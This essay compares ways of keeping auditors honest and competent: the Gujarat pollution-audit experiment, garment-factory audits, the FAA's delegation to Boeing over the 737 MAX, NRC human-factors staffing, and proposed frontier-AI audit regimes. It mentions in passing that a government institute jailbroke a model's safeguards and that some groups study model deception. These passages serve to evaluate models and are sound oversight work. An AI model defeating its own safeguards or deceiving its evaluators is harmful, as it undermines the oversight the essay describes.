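The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each four-member team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But the plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

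Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
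2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

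The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, so they showed compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

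The package cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so the package must have worked mainly by giving them an incentive to report honestly.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of plants within the limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported accurately, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit,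 but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

We cannot tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Weaker evidence suggests that incentive pay had an effect. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay began, with no such jump at the comparison plants, but other things may have changed between the two years.

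A simple calculation suggests why random assignment, re-checks and an adequate fixed fee are all needed. Let *g* be what an auditor gains from a false report, *q* the chance that a re-check exposes it, and *L* what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money will lie if *g* > *qL*. When *q* is 20%, the loss must be more than five times the gain to deter lying. If plants choose their auditors, *g* includes the future work that a reputation for leniency brings in. Random assignment removes most of that gain and leaves only the possibility of a bribe. But without re-checks, *q* is close to zero and the auditor can take both the fixed fee and the bribe. If the fee is below the cost of the work, even an auditor who refuses bribes has a reason to invent readings.

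### Factory audits and the make-up of the team

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. But in 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations in each report and compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so that consistently bad factories would not distort the results. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, whether the visit was announced, and the size of the team.

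Teams reported more violations when their members had more experience and had taken more of the company's courses in auditing skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll. All-male teams reported fewer violations than teams that included women. In interviews, auditors explained that most factory workers were women and most managers were men, and that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. Teams also reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, perhaps because returning auditors look again at the problems found last time or have grown friendly with the managers. Reports also contained fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, which fits the results from Gujarat.

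This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because the teams were not assigned at random. Nobody re-checked the factories either, so a longer list of violations may reflect a fussier auditor or a better one. Still, Short and colleagues' findings on training and team mix concern auditors' ability to discover violations, which no payment scheme can improve directly.

### From factories to AI models

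The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, because AI auditors also need clients. The re-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat the colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days after the auditor, and the law set a numerical limit. A second team could repeat a fixed test of an AI model if the company kept the same version and settings available. But an AI auditor must also judge whether safeguards are adequate and whether managers would delay a risky release, and experts have no agreed way to measure either. Bonuses for matching a second opinion on these questions would reward auditors for guessing what their colleagues will say. It would be safer to pay a fixed fee and have reviewers examine the auditor's evidence and reasoning.

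Random assignment also needs enough suitable auditors. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Their organisations also specialise: Apollo Research mainly studies deception by models, while SecureBio studies biological risks. A lottery among all of them could send experts in the wrong field, so an assigning body would have to draw separately for each speciality, or appoint a lead auditor who hires specialists.

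AI auditors also have few potential clients. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier companies would get about 17% from each. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let other team members take part in the audit if they disclose theirs.

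### The arrangements of 2026

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. The state's House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. These rules remove the most direct financial pressure on the auditor, which still knows that the company will choose again the next year.

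The law does better on competence and access. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated expertise, including in frontier AI safety, although the company is the first to judge who qualifies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the company must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. But the audit centres on the company's own safety framework, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, so a company with a vague framework may find it easier to pass.

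The public will see less than the auditor. A company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, adds that a redacted report goes to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mostly at plants the regulator could credibly threaten to close.

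Two California bills addressed who qualifies AI auditors. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general could have revoked a lax body's licence. Developers could still have chosen the most lenient licensed body, and the legal defence would have given them more reason to do so. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on their ties to the companies they audit. A register lets clients and officials look up an auditor's credentials and complaints against it, but it does not test the auditor's competence.

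Under the voluntary White House accord, each company selects and pays its own outside auditor. It is unclear who else will judge the auditor's competence or read the full report.

Some companies have gone further on access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside examiners with standing access to a company's systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator can notice changes between formal audits and learn whom to ask about them. But the evaluator also sees the same people every day, and Short and colleagues' results on returning auditors suggest that this familiarity is a risk. A company could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators, letting an outside body choose them, and promising in advance not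 to block publication of their findings except to protect real secrets.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who qualifies the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Regulator and plant |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company | Company, under a legal standard of competence | Company and state officials; the public sees a summary or redacted version |
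| California SB 813 (original form) | Company, from licensed bodies | Probably the company, through fees | Attorney general | Certifying body and company; yearly overview to the state |
| California AB 1405 (proposed) | Company | Company | Nobody tests skill; auditors register | Company |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Company, unless it delegates the choice | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

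### Paying from a common pool

None of the AI arrangements clearly takes both selection and payment away from the company. A common pool, funded by a compulsory levy on every frontier developer, could do so. An independent body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them and set their fees. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could punish a critical auditor by withholding the next contract.

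*Frontier AI Auditing* lists such pools among several alternatives, along with payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in risky settings. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between them, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could sell audits, so they would benefit if demand for audits grew. Their concern about who pays is more persuasive because the current system would probably bring some of them business.

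The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first is the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and a review of the whole organisation. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. A pool could pay for audits at any level, so that auditors would not depend on the company for money. Without a legal right to confidential material, however, they would still need the company's permission to see it.

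For the worst risks, insurers seem a weaker choice than a pool. They want accurate information about losses they might have to cover, but a policy has a maximum payout. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion loses no more from a $100 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion accident, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between them.

A pool also gives companies a reason to try to capture whoever runs it, and if they control its board they regain the influence they lost over individual contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes keeping all industry money out of the writing of safety standards, while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants paid nothing into it. The researchers estimated the cost of the new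 system, including extra pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the plants might have found ways to influence the colleges that did the re-checks.

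## Technical competence and reliance on the company's own engineers

Even an honest auditor needs competence, which is the ability to check a company's claims independently. Credentials are only indirect evidence of this ability, since an aerospace engineer with an excellent degree may never have worked on flight-control software. Competence also differs from access to information, because an agency can have every document about a design but employ nobody who would notice a mistake in it.

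The people who built a complicated product are usually the best able to check it. They ran the tests, remember which earlier designs failed, and know much that they never write down. Companies also tend to pay more than governments. Regulators usually get this knowledge in three ways.

The cheapest way for a regulator to get technical expertise is delegation, in which a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. These employees know the product well, but they depend on the company for their salaries and promotions. The regulator's staff may also slowly lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves.

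A regulator can instead borrow specialists for a year or two. In 2024 Stein, Gandhi and colleagues suggested in *Public vs Private Bodies* that governments keep a pool of accredited AI experts from universities and companies, with agreements signed in advance so that they can start quickly. But a specialist who will return to a company has a reason not to offend it, and its competitors may not want to share their secrets with that person. Borrowed staff also tend to leave just as they have learned how the agency works.

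The third way is to pay more. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pay above the normal federal scale. Higher pay can annoy colleagues on ordinary salaries, and companies may still hire the experts away once the agency has trained them. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period when people move between AI companies and audit jobs, in either direction. This protects independence but somewhat reduces competence, since a researcher who waits a year before auditing will have missed several new models.

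### How the FAA delegated work to Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong with delegation. In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the aircraft as an updated version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people on board.

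The FAA then asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports their findings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a longer and harsher account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records.

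Delegation at Boeing worked as follows:

1. American law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. The FAA gave this authority to Boeing as an organisation.
2. Selected Boeing employees became the FAA's representatives inside the company.
3. Boeing wrote certification plans, which explained how it would show that each part of the design met the rules. The FAA decided which plans and documents its own engineers would review and which it would leave to the representatives.
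4. For delegated items, the representatives examined Boeing's tests and analyses and decided whether the design complied.
5. A special FAA office judged the remaining items and supervised the representatives, and the FAA issued the certificate.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegation organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. JATR concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the 737 MAX, although these numbers alone do not prove that the office was too small, because a supervisor need not repeat every check. The FAA delegated about 40% of the certification plans at the start and more as the project went on. It at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, a new flight-control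 function, but later delegated those too.

### How MCAS changed during design

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position on the wing. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

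Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable handling at low speed as the aircraft approached a stall. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One faulty sensor could therefore activate it, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it. On the Lion Air flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

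Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash, though the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed also lacked full information about MCAS, partly because the manual omitted it.

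In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.

### The four-second assumption

If MCAS went wrong, Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it. Its engineers assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the movement before the pilot responded would be

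0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing considered easy to overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA instructions to test pilots. After deliberately causing a fault, they were to allow one second to recognise it and wait another three before reacting. Manufacturers came to use this delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would react. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to correct it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one.

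JATR found no studies supporting the FAA's figure. The three-second part appeared in guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies of private pilots had found that some took many seconds, and occasionally minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumed, even when the pilots expected the event. Yet manufacturers could use the standard figure without justifying it, because they had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

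Boeing had its own warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". One slow response isn't enough to estimate the average, but it was a good reason to test the assumption about response times on ordinary crews. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the result, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

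Anyone at the FAA could have checked the multiplication, but asking where the four seconds came from required some knowledge of how pilots behave.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing described it in fragments across several documents, which were mostly revisions of those for the previous 737 and went to separate groups within the FAA. Boeing never updated some of these documents to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions appeared only in Boeing's internal documents.

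JATR believed that if FAA engineers had seen the whole function, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations did not address. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. JATR made this judgement with hindsight, but its specialists came from nine countries and the European Union, and most had no reason to favour the FAA.

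Poor access and limited competence made each other worse. Some FAA engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the 737 MAX, and an engineer who does not understand what a system does will not know which missing document to ask for.

Boeing's representatives were better informed. In 2015 one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. These were the central technical problems in both crashes. Delegation had therefore put people where they could notice the danger, and they did so more than two years before the first crash. But the House committee found that Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns and that the representative did not pass them to the FAA.

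Boeing's procedures discouraged representatives from contacting the FAA directly. They had to try to settle any question within the delegation organisation first. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify an approved method of showing compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives under pressure may have been more likely to reply, or more afraid to, so the true share could be higher or lower.

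Better engineers would not have solved all of the FAA's problems, because a regulator's managers can ignore its experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing after the agency's technical experts had judged a design unsafe, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

### Could the FAA manage without delegation?

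Defenders of delegation usually argue that no regulator could certify modern aircraft without it. Most aviation authorities delegate, and JATR said that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

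Elwell was defending his own agency's system, and $1.8 billion was only about a tenth of its budget. Hiring would be harder than finding the money, because most of the 10,000 would have to come from manufacturers, and their knowledge would be out of date after some years away from design work. His defence is a convincing argument for some delegation, but it does not justify handing over the safety analysis of an unfamiliar function, which needs a few good engineers, not 10,000. Other aviation authorities publish criteria for which items a manufacturer must bring to them, typically based on how critical and novel the item is and what past experience suggests. JATR could not work out how the FAA's Boeing office decided this.

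Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but changed its terms:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the related safety findings.
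- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and assign its own specialists to advise them.
- Managers who interfere with these employees can face civil penalties.

The first two changes address the MCAS failure most directly. If they had been in force, Boeing would have had to explain the redesign, and someone at the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption. Whether that person would have questioned it would still have depended on whom the FAA had hired.

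The FAA has also adjusted how much it delegates in response to experience. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. This check comes after the design has been approved and covers only the individual aircraft. Since September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors have issued the certificates in alternate weeks.

### Which checks need public experts

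AI companies already do most of their own safety testing, usually without a public official deciding which tests the government should run itself. Stein and colleagues looked for a way to make that choice by comparing nine fields: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They scored each field on features such as how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how few companies dominate the market. Public bodies were more involved where risks were serious and hard to verify, and where a few large companies dominated.

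From this pattern they derived a three-step rule:

1. Ask how critical the check is. If the risk is severe or poorly understood, verification is difficult, or the information is sensitive, the auditor needs to be independent of the company.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large number of routine checks favours private auditors.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers. It may be a public body, an expert whom a public body appoints, or an auditor whom the company selects.

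Under this rule, public bodies and their appointees would run the AI tests that require access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to make a weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could review a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only a model's answers.

The study describes how governments divide the work, but does not measure whether the arrangements prevent harm. Some of the scores are also crude. Stein and colleagues estimated public concern, for instance, from the number of Google News results. A regulator can also be formally in charge of every stage and still know little about the part that matters. The study counts aviation among the fields with high public involvement, although Boeing's own employees made many of the findings on the 737 MAX.

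The rule is a sensible first way to sort checks, but it needs an addition, because the MCAS case shows that a check that looked routine can become critical when the design changes. If a company retrains a model or gives it new tools after a private auditor has tested it, someone should reconsider whether a public expert needs to examine it.

### How many experts

Technical specialists make up most of the audit staff at public bodies that assess complex products themselves. At the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, they account for over 70% of audit teams, according to Stein and colleagues. Bodies that mainly supervise private auditors can employ more generalists.

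Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. They scaled staff numbers in the other fields to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They called the result a rough first estimate and warned that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits.

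The original calculation's figure of $25 billion for the industry's revenue is badly out of date. In August 2026 Reuters reported, from one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That figure covers worldwide sales and projects recent revenue over a full year, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, one company now probably earns more than the calculation assumed for the whole industry. Scaling the staff estimate in proportion would raise it from hundreds towards a thousand or more.

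Proportional scaling is probably wrong, though, because a model does not need twice as many auditors when its sales double. A better guide is the number of companies, models and threats to examine. Stein and colleagues thought that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to 12 auditors. Suppose that six companies each have one model being tested for four threats at once. The public body would then need 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 auditors. It would need fewer if it spread the tests over the year, and more if companies released models faster. An estimate of hundreds therefore still seems reasonable.

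### Staffing at the British and American institutes

Britain has come closest to building such a team. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, using a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. AI companies can offer several times as much once shares are included, but the institute has still recruited from them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is better evidence of competence than its headcount, budget or salaries, because its staff had to defeat the safeguards themselves.

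The American centre started with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. It still hired Paul Christiano as its first head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

By mid-2026 the centre was reportedly in turmoil. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional post by a former White House staffer who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, says that senior officials dismissed a new head within days of his hiring, although he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also relays reports that the remaining staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not communicate with other agencies. The author says he knows nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. A disclaimer that the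 post does not give OpenAI's views suggests that he has a tie to a company affected by the government's decisions, so his account needs confirmation from others.

His argument about the consequences is still plausible. At the time, the government was restricting the release of new models by Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Hyperdimensional, officials could not say what a company would have to do to satisfy them, and so would refuse every request for a general release. That prediction was too strong, since OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra would reach paying ChatGPT users within days. But officials who cannot evaluate a safety claim have no good basis for accepting or rejecting it. The FAA accepted Boeing's claim about pilots without examining it, and an equally uninformed agency under public pressure may block a safe product.

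Brundage and colleagues give a related reason for developing private auditors: to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise. Where one organisation lacks the necessary range of expertise, they suggest subcontractors or consortia. Private teams could keep working if a minister or president dismantled the government's team, though they would still need access. A government that wanted to run its most sensitive tests itself could protect its experts with fixed-term contracts and a multi-year budget, and pay outside specialists to repeat some of their work.

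## Which professions a safety body needs

Boeing's assumption about pilots was as much a question for psychologists as for engineers. Most safety bodies hire from several professions to cover such questions. Their work is multidisciplinary if several professions contribute, even if each works alone, and interdisciplinary if they answer one shared question with a shared method.

Suppose a safety body assesses an AI model that advises nurses on drug doses. In a multidisciplinary assessment, an engineer might measure how often the model is wrong, a pharmacologist might list the most dangerous errors, and a psychologist might ask nurses how much they trust the model. All their reports could be accurate without showing how many patients would receive a harmful dose. To find out, the three specialists could design one experiment together, in which nurses use the model while it makes errors chosen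 by the pharmacologist.

Officials use the word "interdisciplinary" loosely. In May 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formed an "interdisciplinary" team to learn from the Three Mile Island accident. The *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* describes the members only as engineers and scientists, so we cannot tell from the label whether any of them studied human behaviour.

### The argument for a mix

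The usual argument for hiring several professions runs as follows:

1. Serious failures often have causes that belong to different professions, such as a faulty valve, a misleading light and a poor training course.
2. Each profession learns to notice some of these causes and tends to overlook others.
3. A body that employs one profession will therefore miss some causes.
4. If it hires the missing professions, it will find those causes and act on them.

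How much a second team adds depends on how far its findings overlap with the first team's. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards and a team of engineers finds 70. A second team with the same training also finds 70, but only five of them are new. A team of psychologists finds only 40, but 20 are new, so it adds four times as much as the second team of engineers. If the psychologists had found only two new hazards, the second team of engineers would have been the better choice. Safety bodies rarely have figures like these, so they have to judge the overlap from past failures.

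Accident records support the claim about mixed causes. In May 1988 the psychologist Neville Moray told the NRC's commissioners that human error causes or contributes to 50% to 80% of accidents and incidents in almost all industries (transcript of *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations*, 1988). He included mistakes in design, maintenance and management as well as slips by operators. Few accidents would fall outside a definition this wide, so the percentages are little help in deciding whom to hire.

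At the same meeting, Moray called the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant essentially a management accident, and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, objected that the reactor's design was also at fault. Moray agreed. Managers had decided to run an unusual experiment, which took the reactor into an unsafe state where its design flaws became important. A nuclear engineer and a management specialist could each have explained part of the accident.

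### How the nuclear industry discovered human factors

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with machines and procedures. Before 1979 it had little influence on the design of American nuclear plants. Early in the accident at Three Mile Island that year, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some of the instruments they needed were on the back of the control panel.

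The Kemeny Commission traced such faults to a widespread belief that the danger lay in the equipment. Regulators and companies had looked for the worst possible equipment failure and carefully studied the sudden break of a huge pipe. Automatic systems handle such a break because people cannot respond fast enough. Small failures are much more common, and a small leak develops slowly and leaves more to the operators. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's systems safety division, testified that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good". On that view, operators could only improve matters, so leaving them out of a safety analysis was the cautious choice.

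The NRC also ordered its own inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. His group hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors company, to examine the control room. Essex's specialists attributed the operators' mistakes to the room's design, the procedures and the training. Rogovin's group concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware, a view close to the Kemeny Commission's.

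The National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988), by a panel that Moray chaired, lists warnings about the problem that came before both inquiries. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission said that control rooms and operator training were getting too little attention. In 1975 Sandia Laboratory found flaws in the safety panels at the Zion plant. A year later the power industry's own research institute criticised five typical control rooms, and in 1977 a contractor's report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was just as critical of 18 more. The panel thought the industry had ignored these warnings mainly because its engineers had adopted methods that worked in coal- and oil-fired plants.

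The history of Three Mile Island weakens the claim that each profession overlooks problems in another's field. The two people who warned of the operators' mistake before the accident were both engineers. Training makes a person more likely to notice some causes of accidents, but an alert person without that training can notice them too.

### What the NRC hired and how long it lasted

In 1980 the NRC created a Division of Human Factors Safety to review control rooms and procedures, and set up separate units for research. Its spending on human-factors research rose from $340,000 in 1977 to a peak of $5.5 million in 1982, which was still only 2.2% of its research budget. The plan it adopted in 1983 covered subjects including staffing, training, licensing examinations, procedures and management, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*.

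The new specialists' work had practical results. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), the NRC's review of the ten years since the accident, reported that every plant owner had compared the tasks its operators had to perform with the instruments in the control room. Almost every control room had gained a display that showed the most important measurements together. Owners had agreed to provide simulators, and an operator now needed 80% to pass the written examination. The NRC said it knew of no serious uncorrected flaw in control-room design. The agency was again judging its own work, but outsiders could verify the displays and simulators.

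The research did not last as long. The NRC ended the programme in 1985 and by 1987 was funding only studies of human reliability, which estimate how often people make particular errors. The panel could not establish why, but people it spoke to mentioned cuts across the government, managers who doubted the value of the work, disappointment with its usefulness to regulators, and a belief that the industry had solved the main problems within five years of the accident.

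The NRC's way of ranking safety problems may also have worked against human factors. Its staff assigned priorities using rough estimates of what each solution would achieve and cost. In May 1983, the official in charge of the ranking told a meeting of advisers that training resident inspectors obviously affected safety, but that the effect was indirect and did not suit this kind of ranking (NRC, *Subcommittee on Human Factors*, 1983). The chairman added that some members thought it might be stretching the method to use it for human factors at all. An agency that distributes money by such estimates will tend to give less to problems that are hard to quantify.

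When the NRC's human-factors research stopped, the agency lost specialists as well as the findings of those years. Moray told the commissioners that their good human-factors people had scattered to other jobs, leaving "one or two". He thought it would be hard to recruit replacements who had watched the first programme end. He also warned that if the regulator did not take human factors seriously, many plant owners would conclude that they didn't need to either. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked for $2 million to $3 million a year for the research, roughly 1% of the research budget at its 1982 level.

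The NRC began planning a new programme in June 1987. The National Research Council panel recommended that a human-factors specialist run it as a separate branch, with a team from several disciplines. It also recommended that behavioural scientists review the programme's proposals and draft reports, and that researchers have access to simulators and experienced operators. Moray explained that designers could already look up how to arrange dials and panels, so this needed little new research. Management and maintenance were less well understood. Both inquiries had found management at fault, yet since 1975 the NRC had published only eight reports on organisation and management, compared with 23 on qualifications and licensing.

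The revival was slow. The NRC (1998) acknowledged that in the mid-1990s the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had described the agency's latest plan as more a catalogue of current activities than a plan. Human-factors staff still review control-room designs for licences and carry out research, according to the NRC's *Human Factors* page, so the profession has kept a place in the agency for more than 40 years. Its position seems to have been most secure where the NRC needed it for a licensing decision and least secure where it depended on a research budget.

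### The CDC's mix of professions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began in Atlanta in 1946 as a malaria control agency. Engineers and entomologists did most of the work, which was killing mosquitoes, and only seven medical officers were on duty. As the agency took on other diseases, it hired more physicians, laboratory scientists, statisticians and epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through a population. Behavioural scientists and anthropologists joined later. By 2020 the CDC employed people in about 170 occupations.

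Since 1951 the CDC has trained many of its investigators through the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year programme. After a few weeks of classes, officers work under an experienced supervisor at the agency or in a state or local health department. Almost everyone in the first class was a physician, but later classes have included veterinarians, nurses and scientists with doctorates. All of them learn to define what counts as a case, search for cases, describe who fell ill, when and where, and compare the sick with similar people who stayed well. This shared method makes their work interdisciplinary, because a veterinarian and a physician can use it to investigate an outbreak together.

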